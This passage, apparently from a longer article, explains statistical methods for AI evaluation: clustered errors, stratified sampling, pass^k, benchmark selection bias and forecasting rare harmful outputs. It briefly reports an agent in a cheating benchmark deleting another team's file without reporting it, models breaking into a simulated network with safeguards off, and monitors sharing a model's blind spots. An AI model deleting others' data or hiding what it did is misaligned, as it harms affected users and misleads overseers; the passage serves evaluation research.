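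Suppose the n items come in groups of m. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the scores of two items in the same group. It is 0 if a failure on one item is no guide to the others, and 1 if the items in a group always pass or fail together. If each score has variance σ², the total for a group has variance mσ² from the items themselves, plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. This is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent items. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give the same precision, is therefore

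n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 items in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the effective sample size is 1,000/2.5, or 400. If none of the 1,000 tests found a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 0.75% rather than 0.3%.

A tester with clean results cannot measure ρ, because every item has the same score. The cautious approach is to assume that all items in a group pass or fail together and count each group as a single test. This leaves 250 tests and a bound of 1.2%.

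When there are failures, a *clustered standard error* accounts for the grouping without a separate estimate of ρ. The tester subtracts the average score from each item's score, adds up the differences within each group, and squares each group's total. Adding these squares, taking the square root and dividing by n gives the standard error. Differences within a group cancel out if its items are unrelated and accumulate if they fail together. With only a couple of dozen groups, the method tends to make the result look too precise.

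Clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones, according to work by Evan Miller (2024) cited in *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so when it is three times larger, 900 items give only as much precision as 100 independent ones. *evalci* also reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that, after correcting for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not statistically significant.

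### More prompts or more runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can succeed on a prompt in one run and fail on it in the next. According to *evalci*, two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Testers therefore often run each prompt several times and average the results.

Repeated runs of a prompt form a group, so the same formula applies. Here ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between prompts. If a model always passes some prompts and always fails others, ρ is 1 and repeats add no information. If it has the same chance of failing on every prompt, ρ is 0 and a repeat is as good as a new prompt.

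Suppose ρ is 0.5 and a tester has the budget for 1,000 runs. Running 1,000 prompts once each gives an effective sample size of 1,000. Running 100 prompts ten times each gives 182, and running ten prompts 100 times each gives 20. Repeating those ten prompts more times would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ. To estimate an average failure rate, the tester should use the runs on new prompts as long as the budget also covers writing and scoring them.

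Repeating a task is the right choice when the claim is about that particular task. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in about 16% of its runs on one task, so a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on a single hard task. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how the models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had to break into a simulated company network on their own. The network's designers had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), so with 95% confidence, its chance of success on this network is at least 78%. One success would have been enough to show that it could do the task, and the other 11 show that it does so reliably.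 But the 12 runs can't be used to estimate what share of other company networks it could break into, because they all used the same network.

A prompt's wording can also affect every item at once. When Yang and Wang asked Claude Opus 5 for a full solution, it rejected only one of 20 impossible beam designs. On a new set, they asked only whether each design was feasible, and it rejected all 40 impossible ones, including some it accepted when asked for a full solution. Testing more beams with the original wording would have made the estimate more precise without revealing the effect of the wording.

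### Twenty-five scenarios

Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows how these points affect a published ranking. Gray Swan tests AI models for safety and security problems, and one of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is its rate of cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios are set in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

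GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate.

Each of the 25 scenarios accounts for four percentage points of the score, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Replacing a single scenario could therefore close the 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. Gray Swan would have to replace at least 15 scenarios to bring Gemini 3.8 Flash down to 4.1%. The tracker is good evidence that the models at the top cheat far less in such scenarios than those at the bottom, but weak evidence about the order of the leaders.

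Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If the calculation used only the variation between repeated runs of the same 25 scenarios, the interval reflects only the model's inconsistency. If it also treated the scenarios as a sample, the interval also reflects chance in which scenarios Gray Swan wrote.

If a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, it could still cheat in as many as 11% of similar ones, at 95% confidence, no matter how often Gray Swan repeated each run. That calculation treats the 25 scenarios as a random sample of some larger set. Gray Swan's researchers wrote them rather than sampling them from what companies ask agents to do, so the scores don't estimate how often a customer's agent will cheat.

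### What older fields concluded

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing could not measure the reliability required of software in systems such as aircraft controls, where designers may accept no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

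In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by working out how evidence should change a tester's beliefs. If a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, the chance of another t failure-free hours is only about one half. If a tester starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely and then sees 3,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 3,000 uses will be clean is also about one half. A service with a million uses a day handles 3,000 uses in just over four minutes.

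Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the margin of error only falls to 20% of the count after about 96 deaths.

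AI testers can work faster than these engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a short question takes seconds rather than hours. If a computer can score the answers, three million tests may be practical, enough for a bound of one failure in a million. But the scoring must be nearly perfect. If an automatic grader misses a fifth of all failures, 3,000 clean results give a bound of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind. For tasks that take an agent all day, or that only an expert can mark, even 3,000 tests may be impractical.

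### Needing fewer tests by assuming more

One response to these figures is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. A tester who knows how a system works, or has years of experience with similar ones, should need less new evidence.

Suppose a tester wants to be 95% sure that a model fails on at most 0.1% of uses. Before testing, she believes there is some chance that it never fails on this mix of tasks. To be cautious, she assumes that if it does fail, its failure rate is just above 0.1%, the unacceptable rate that is hardest to detect. If she starts out 50% sure that the model never fails, she needs 2,943 tests without a failure, only slightly fewer than the rule of three requires. She needs 747 if she starts out 90% sure, and none if she starts out 95% sure.

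She needs fewer tests only because of her initial belief, and someone who doesn't share it has no reason to accept the result. Littlewood and Strigini made this objection for very reliable systems, arguing that an assessor can be very confident after a feasible amount of testing only if they were nearly that confident at the start.

Such confidence often comes from an earlier version of the same model. If the old version passed 2,000 tests and the new one is at least as good on every kind of task, another 1,000 passes by the new version bring the total to 3,000. But a new version can be better on average and still be worse at a particular kind of task, in which case the earlier 2,000 tests can't be counted toward the new version's total.

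Testing a system's parts separately can save far more tests. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses, and a separate monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in a million uses. A tester can support each one-in-1,000 rate with a few thousand suitable tests, but would need three million to support the one-in-a-million rate by testing the combined system directly.

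Butler and Finelli considered this argument for software written in several versions by separate teams, and objected that the assumption of independence needs evidence. Knight and Leveson had already tested it in 1986, with 27 versions of one program and a million test cases. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because different programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. A model and its monitor may have learned from much the same text, so there is reason to expect them to share blind spots. If the model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses and the monitor misses one in ten of those errors, dangerous errors get through once in 10,000 uses, 100 times as often as the calculation assuming independence predicted. To discover this, the tester has to check the monitor on the model's own errors,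 and collecting even 100 of them takes about 100,000 tests.

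## Drawing a sample when performance is uneven

Three thousand clean tests are no evidence about a kind of task that none of them included. When performance is uneven, a tester has to plan where the items come from as well as how many to run. A good plan has five steps:

1. Divide the task family into groups on which the model's failure rate may differ. Each group is a *stratum*.
2. Draw items at random from every stratum, including the rare ones.
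3. Write close variants of some items, changing only details that shouldn't affect the difficulty.
4. Run some items several times.
5. Combine the results, weighting each stratum by its share of real use.

*Stratified sampling*, which samples each stratum separately, catches weak spots that testers can name in advance but that a random sample would rarely include. Testing variants of a task can reveal that a model handles one version and fails on the next, and repeating a prompt can reveal that the model answers correctly only some of the time. A sample with extra items from the rare strata no longer resembles real use, so testers weight the results to correct for this.

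### Choosing the strata

Dividing test items into strata helps most when failure rates differ a lot between strata and little within them. Testers should define the strata by features they can see before scoring, such as document length or the presence of an image. If they redraw the boundaries after seeing the failures, they can nearly always find a group that has a high failure rate by chance, so they need to test fresh items to confirm the pattern.

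With stratified sampling, a tester who sorted boards by their distance from the solution and tried a handful at each distance would very likely have found that Bhatia's puzzle model failed on nearly solved ones. But the tester would have had to think of sorting by distance, and stratified sampling doesn't help find weaknesses that are spread across all the groups the tester chose.

Morris and colleagues discuss three sources of categories for describing a model's abilities, and testers can use the same three for strata. Psychologists' lists of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, have a manageable ten to twenty entries, but a weakness in "memory" may not cause trouble with any particular job. Lists of practical skills are closer to what users want but can be very long, and one European catalogue has about 14,000 entries. Records of what people ask models to do are the most direct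 source, although they go out of date as users and the economy change.

Usage records also supply the weights for the last step. They are least useful for rare tasks, which may not appear at all in a few months of records. A sensible compromise is to take the common strata from the records and add by hand any rare ones where a failure would be serious.

### Splitting the budget

Suppose a third law firm wants to know how often a model misreads its leases and what the mistakes will cost. One lease in a hundred gives the tenant an option to buy the building, and a tenant who misses the deadline because of a misreading loses a lot of money. The true figures, which the tester doesn't know yet, are these:

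| Stratum | Share of use | Failure rate | Cost of a failure | Expected cost per lease reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 1% | $100 | $0.80 |
| Handwritten amendments | 19% | 20% | $100 | $3.80 |
| Option to buy | 1% | 10% | $20,000 | $20.00 |
| All leases | 100% | 4.7% | | $24.60 |

The best way to divide 1,000 tests depends on whether the firm wants to estimate failures or cost, because the amended leases cause most of the failures and the option leases cause most of the cost.

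Let W be a stratum's share of use, L the cost of a failure, p the failure rate and n the number of tests. The stratum contributes W²L²p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the estimated cost. Each extra test in the stratum reduces that contribution by about W²L²p(1 − p)/n². If one more test would help more in one stratum than in another, the tester should move tests there, so the best split is the one at which an extra test helps equally everywhere. This gives

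n ∝ W × L × √(p(1 − p)).

Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman, who published the version without costs in 1934. Setting L to 1 in every stratum gives the allocation for estimating the failure rate instead. If items in some strata are more expensive to score, each stratum's share is divided by the square root of its price per item, so leases that take a lawyer four times as long to check get half as many tests.

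The table compares four ways of dividing the 1,000 tests. The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces.

| Plan | Standard | Amended | Option | Standard error of failure rate | Standard error of cost per lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 800 | 190 | 10 | 0.63 points | $19.00 |
| Best for the failure rate | 502 | 479 | 19 | 0.50 points | $13.80 |
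| Best for the cost | 105 | 101 | 794 | 1.08 points | $2.40 |
| Compromise | 250 | 250 | 500 | 0.70 points | $2.80 |

A sample drawn in proportion to use gives a decent estimate of the failure rate but a useless one of the cost. It includes ten option leases, and there is a 35% chance that the model reads all ten correctly. If it does, the firm would expect to lose about $4.60 per lease, when the true figure is $24.60. The compromise sample loses little accuracy on either estimate.

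Stratifying only modestly improves the estimate of the failure rate. A simple random sample of 1,000 leases has a standard error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.63 points for the proportional plan. The main reason to stratify is to ensure that the sample includes the strata that matter.

The formula requires failure rates, which the tester doesn't yet know. One solution is to run a small pilot, say 50 items per stratum, and use the results to allocate the remaining tests. If a stratum has no failures in the pilot, setting p = 0 would give it no further tests. But by the rule of three, 50 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, so a cautious tester would use 6% for that stratum.

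Some claims apply to only one stratum. If the firm's insurer requires evidence that the model misreads at most 1% of option leases, the tester needs about 300 option-lease tests without an error, however rare those leases are. The tester sets aside those tests first and can then divide the rest of the sample by Neyman allocation.

Finding enough items may be harder than paying for the tests. A firm would need an archive of 50,000 leases to find 500 with an option to buy. A tester can write artificial leases, but the result then applies to artificial leases, and someone has to check that they are as difficult as real ones.

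The overall failure rate is estimated by multiplying each stratum's observed rate by its share of use and adding the results. If the compromise plan found failures at the true rates, the unweighted share of failures would be 10.25%. Weighting gives the true overall rate, 0.8 × 1% + 0.19 × 20% + 0.01 × 10% = 4.7%. The firm can also try other weights without running another test. If amended leases rise from 19% to 29% of the work and standard ones fall to 70%, the failure rate becomes 6.6%. When one sample has to serve many users with different mixes, the χ²-radius measures how much the reweighting reduces precision.

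### Variants and repeated runs

A tester who has run each item once knows that the model passed or failed, but not whether it would do the same again. Two measures describe this. For a prompt that the model gets right with probability p on each independent run, they are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and

pass^k = pᵏ, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

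If a model has a 70% chance of succeeding on each of four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@4) is 99%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 24%. The relevant measure is pass@4 for a programmer who can run the code and discard the failures, but pass^4 for someone whose agent sends emails without review.

For a whole set of prompts, testers calculate each measure for every prompt and then average the results. The order matters because models with the same overall success rate can differ in consistency. Suppose two models each get 97% of all attempts right. One has a 97% chance on every prompt, so its pass^4 is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, and its pass@4 is almost 100%. The other always answers 97% of the prompts correctly and always fails the rest, so both its measures are 97%. A wide gap between pass@k and pass^k is a sign that a model is inconsistent. If the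 two are equal but below 100%, some tasks are probably beyond the model.

Testers who run each prompt more than k times can use every run to estimate pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed. If a model gets five of six runs right, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of them avoid the failure. The usual estimate of pass^4 is therefore 5/15, or one third. Calculating (5/6)⁴ gives 48%, and on average this shortcut overestimates the model's consistency.

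Testers can also check whether a model performs consistently across variants of an item. For a lease, a tester might change the names, reorder two clauses or move the amendment to a different page. If the original was on the internet, passing it but failing the variants also suggests that the model had memorised the answer.

Testing several variants of a task, and running each one several times, helps distinguish a weak spot from general unreliability when both produce the same failure rate. Suppose a model is run four times on each of four variants and gets 4 of the 16 answers wrong. If all four wrong answers are on the same variant, the model has a weak spot, and a user with that version of the task will fail however often they retry. If each variant has one wrong answer, the model can do every version of the task but is unreliable, and taking the most common answer from several runs would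 probably fix the problem.

Testers should choose the items for variants and repeats at random. If they add variants only to items the model has failed, the extra failures will inflate the average failure rate. They should average the runs within each variant, and then the variants within each item, before combining items, so that an item with 16 answers doesn't count 16 times. Because answers to variants of the same item are related, the effective sample size depends mostly on the number of items.

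### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) uses both variants and repeats to measure how consistently models answer questions that people find easy. Its 544 prompts are grouped into 136 families, 79 with images and 57 with text only. Each family has an original prompt, the *seed*, and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

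The researchers began with social media posts that showed leading models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts, sorted them into 23 narrow abilities, and wrote new seeds for each ability. A seed had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In all, 321 seeds met the requirements, and the final benchmark covers 20 of the 23 abilities.

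Faisal (2026) adds in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that at least three of four human raters had to answer each final seed correctly. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The researchers ran each prompt six times on each model, without web search or code.

The study covered 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once. They averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) on the main measure, *family pass^4*, which requires consistent success across runs and variants. The Family Reliability Gap, which is the difference between the share of families a model solves at least once and the share it solves every time, ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models.

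OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, 92.4%. According to Faisal, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Faisal reports that under pass^4, a model earns credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct, four on each of the four prompts. If the top models' errors were independent, their error rate of about 3% would give a score of 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The researchers found 85.8%, so the errors must be clustered. A reader who took "pass^4" to mean that a family needs only four correct answers would calculate 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, and could wrongly conclude from the close match that the errors are scattered at random.

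GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are tightly clustered. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, that rate would give a family pass^4 of 70%, but the actual figure was 92.4%. It failed roughly ten of the 136 families. If those ten contain nearly all of its wrong answers, it got more than a quarter of the answers in them wrong and almost none elsewhere. A tester who found these families could tell users which requests to check, which isn't possible from the 2.2% error rate alone.

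Even a model that solves every family at least once may never solve a particular variant. The family score can be the same whether the model fails repeatedly on one variant or occasionally on all four. Reporting pass@4 and pass^4 separately for each prompt would distinguish these two patterns of failure.

Clustering also matters for long tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step jobs if errors compound. At 97% accuracy with independent errors, more than half of 23-step jobs would fail. But if errors cluster in certain kinds of step, a job that repeats one kind will either nearly always succeed or often fail, depending on the kind.

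Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. This is partly because 58% of the prompts include an image, but models were also about twice as likely to fail on a prompt with an image as on one without. Extra reasoning time also helped much less on images than on text. A tester should therefore put prompts with images in a separate stratum, and a company whose users send only text should leave that stratum out of its average.

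Although each model gave more than 3,000 answers, the benchmark's precision depends on its 136 families. The researchers calculated their confidence intervals with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the results and measures how much the score varies. They drew whole families to keep related answers together. A Wilson interval for Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 80.5%, based on 136 families, runs from about 73% to 86%. Fable 5.2's 73.7% falls just inside it, so the benchmark gives only modest evidence that Gemini 4 Carbon is more consistent on such questions.

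### Why failures on chosen prompts are not a failure rate

The researchers kept only seeds that had already caused a failure, which removed the questions that models always get right. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% failure rate therefore doesn't apply to easy questions in general.

Suppose there are 10,000 easy questions. Models are never wrong on 9,500 of them and are wrong 20% of the time on the other 500, so the true failure rate is 1%. If we run each question 20 times, four times on each of five models, and keep only those with at least one failure, we keep about 494 of the 500 and none of the 9,500. The failure rate on the questions we keep is 20%. If models were wrong 20% of the time on only 50 of the 10,000 questions and never wrong on the rest, the true failure rate would be 0.1%, but the rate on the questions we keep would still be 20%. The benchmark score is therefore compatible with almost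 any failure rate in ordinary use.

To estimate a rate, the researchers would have to start with a random sample of what users ask and keep all of it. Knowing how many candidate seeds they rejected wouldn't be enough, because they wrote the candidates themselves and modelled them on mistakes people had shared online.

The human requirement has the opposite effect. The researchers kept questions that most raters got right and at least one model got wrong, so the benchmark can't show whether people or models are more reliable on easy questions in general. Even after this selection, the raters' score of 90.8% is lower than the top models' score on a single try. The raters' score also can't be compared with family pass^4, because it measures single attempts.

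Selection can also bias comparisons between models. Four of the five models in the panel came from Google or Anthropic. If models from the same developer share weaknesses, the seeds will include more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models, which might account for part of OpenAI's lead. The panel is also older than the models at the top of the ranking, so weaknesses that first appeared in newer models could not have influenced the choice of seeds.

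The benchmark still suits its intended purpose. To find out whether models still have weak spots on easy tasks, it makes sense to look where earlier models had them. The perfect scores for solving each family at least once, together with 85.8% for solving it every time, are good evidence that weak spots remain. Kelly's team keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them, and is offering prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Those questions will keep the benchmark difficult but, like the existing prompts, will be unsuitable for estimating a failure rate.

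### Can one number measure unevenness?

If testers knew how uneven a model was, they might know how carefully to stratify. The index that Morris and colleagues propose is an attempt to put a number on it. They first compare the model with people on each task:

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of human scores. They then cap z, for example at 3 and −3, so that one extraordinary result can't swamp the rest. The list of capped values is the model's *jaggedness profile*. The *jaggedness index*, J, is the standard deviation of those values:

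J = √[(1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²],

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the capped values.

The worked example uses the benchmarks AIME 2025, a mathematics competition scored out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Human competitors average 6.24 on AIME (standard deviation 3.5), and people average 64.2% on the puzzles (standard deviation 22.8 percentage points).

| Model | Mathematics | z | Visual puzzles | z | Average z | J |
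|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

By this measure, Gemini became more capable and less jagged. But with only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values, so its fall from 1.50 to 0.91 means the puzzle score moved closer to the mathematics score. Morris and colleagues use the figures to illustrate the method and do not endorse the two benchmarks as a measure of overall ability.

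Changing the test categories can affect J as much as changing the model. Suppose a tester replaces the single mathematics test with three, in algebra, geometry and number theory, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 on each. J falls from 1.50 to 1.30. A tester could make almost any model's performance look more even by adding more tests of what the model does well.

The human baseline matters just as much. AIME competitors are among the best young mathematicians, whereas the puzzle scores come from a broader group. An average adult would score close to zero on AIME, so against ordinary adults both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3 Pro. The cap would hide the improvement in mathematics, so a tester looking for capability spikes should keep the uncapped values.

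Even with a good baseline and sensible categories, J is of little use for drawing a sample. A model that is far worse than people at everything has a J of 0, and so does a model that is far better at everything. Neyman allocation requires the failure rate in each stratum, which J doesn't provide. The profile is more useful because it shows the areas where the model lags behind people and where its failures may surprise users. A tester could run a pilot in those areas first.

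Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing the profile from benchmarks with the one users experience. A mismatch might mean that people have trouble prompting the model, or that the benchmarks don't represent the tasks people use it for.

### When the benchmark and the work differ

Gans's result about benchmarks and real use follows from a line of algebra if we describe both as mixes of the same strata. Let w be a stratum's share of an organisation's work, b its share of the benchmark, and ℓ the model's average loss on it, such as its failure rate. Then

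loss in use − loss on the benchmark = Σ(w − b) × ℓ.

The shares w and b each add up to 1, so the differences w − b add up to 0. The weighted sum of these differences is positive if the model does worse, on balance, in the strata that are more common in the organisation's use than in the benchmark. A stratum that is equally common in both adds nothing to this sum, even if it is the organisation's most common task.

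Suppose a vendor tests its model on a set of leases that is 95% standard and 5% amended. The benchmark failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%. Compared with the benchmark, the third law firm's mix of leases changes the failure rate by (0.80 − 0.95) × 1% = −0.15 points for standard leases, (0.19 − 0.05) × 20% = 2.8 points for amended leases, and 0.1 points for option leases. The firm will therefore see a failure rate of 4.7% with the same model.

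This calculation takes the failure rates as given. Gans's earlier model, in which knowledge is a set of points along a line of tasks, explains why a benchmark might go wrong in this direction even without an unusual customer. The correct answers vary along the line like a random walk, so knowing the answer at one point helps with nearby tasks and less with distant ones. For a task x between known points at a and c, the model's expected squared error is

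(x − a)(c − x) / (c − a).

This error averages X/6 across a gap of length X. If the points fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ. But randomly chosen tasks fall mostly in the longer gaps, like the walker on Gans's bridge, so the gap around such a task averages 2/λ. Users therefore face an average error of 1/(3λ), twice what the average would be on a benchmark that weighted every gap equally, 1/(6λ).

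So in this model, users experience twice the error that the benchmark measures. Some organisations would adopt the system because of the lower figure and end up worse off. Gans uses a random walk because it keeps the mathematics simple, so the factor is unlikely to be exactly two in practice. A benchmark with the same number of questions on every topic, broad or narrow, will overstate an AI system's performance if the system's knowledge is weakest on the broad topics. A random sample of users' actual tasks avoids this because it weights each topic by how often it comes up in use.

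A benchmark can also omit a stratum entirely, and reweighting can't correct for that. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* summarises research that compared benchmarks for AI agents with the range of human work. OpenAI's GDPval had the broadest coverage, at 47.8% of work activities. All the benchmarks together covered 56.5% of activities, but 85.4% of the 41 categories of skill. Uneven performance makes it unsafe to infer, as a vendor might, that a model can do an untested activity because it has shown the necessary skills on other tasks.

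Gans recommends that providers report performance by category of task, and that organisations consider auditing their own mix of tasks before committing to a system. The lease vendor could publish its two failure rates, 1% on standard leases and 20% on amended ones, instead of a single figure of 1.95%. The firm could then calculate most of its own failure rate by counting last year's leases of each type, and spend its testing budget on the option leases, which the vendor never tried.

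## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in any sample a tester could realistically collect, even a well-stratified one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would occur more than 2,500 times a day, but a random test of 1,000 messages would miss it 99.9% of the time.

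*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) calls this problem *low-probability estimation*. The task is to estimate efficiently how often a model's outputs meet a yes-or-no test over a given mix of inputs. Counting failures works if they occur more than about once in n tests. If they are much rarer, the count is almost always zero, which is consistent with both a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and one of 10⁻²⁰. The rule of three then gives an upper bound but no estimate.

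Testers have two main ways to estimate failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. They can measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure and extrapolate to a larger number of prompts, or they can change the model so that it fails often and then correct for the change.

### Prompts that nearly failed

A language model can refuse a harmful request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that the model shows a given behaviour in response to it. This probability can be anything from 0 to 1, but a single run shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time.

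In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always output its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated words partly at random, as chatbots usually do, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 runs each. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

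Suppose two testers each run 1,000 prompts once, on different models, and see no failures. Their results look identical, but the second model is much safer if its worst prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a failure each time it is run, while the first model's worst prompt has a 5% chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Jones, Tong and colleagues, uses these chances, called elicitation probabilities, to forecast failures too rare to appear in the sample. It found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the number of prompts.

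Measuring an elicitation probability can take little compute. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a tester with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular sentence is by multiplying the probabilities of its words, without generating any text. Jones and colleagues mostly did this, using one specific harmful sentence for each topic. If many different answers would count as harmful, the tester has to run the prompt repeatedly and count the harmful answers.

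### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

The *Gumbel-tail method* starts by converting each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score. One in a million becomes −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5, 50% becomes 0.4 and 99% becomes 4.6.

The tester then takes the ten highest scores. In an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 1,000 scores at least as high as the top one, two in 1,000 score at least as high as the runner-up, and so on down to ten in 1,000. Let S be this fraction. The tester plots log S against the score and fits a straight line,

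log S = aψ + b,

by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.

The worst of n prompts should have a score that about one prompt in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast,

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Equation 5 of the 2025 paper mistakenly has log n − b instead of log n + b; the line before it leads to the formula above. The tester converts the forecast score Q back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

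Suppose the fitted line has a = −3 and b = −12.9. For 1,000 prompts, log n is 6.91, so Q = −(6.91 − 12.9)/(−3) = −2.00, and the elicitation probability of the worst prompt is about 0.06%. Larger numbers of prompts give these forecasts:

| Prompts | log n | Forecast score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −2.00 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | −1.23 | 3.3% |
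| 100,000 | 11.51 | −0.46 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.31 | 48% |

With the sign slip, the formula would put the worst of 1,000 prompts at 99.9%.

If the 1,000 prompts lie on this line, the tester has less than one chance in 1,000 of seeing a failure when she runs each of them once. If users send 100,000 such prompts once each, the same line implies one or two failures. Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one failure across all those prompts the *aggregate risk*, which can be high even when no single prompt is likely to fail.

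The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which log S becomes nearly straight at high scores. They justify this choice by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the main evidence for the method is how well it predicts.

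### How well the forecasts did

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, they had a Claude model without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful information. They split the prompts into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets that didn't overlap, and forecast the worst prompt in each deployment set for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

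Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, including evaluations of only 100 prompts, the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Since 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses would not matter in practice, because the probabilities were tiny and the average error in absolute terms was less than two percentage points. Still, a tester can't tell from a single forecast whether it is one of the bad ones.

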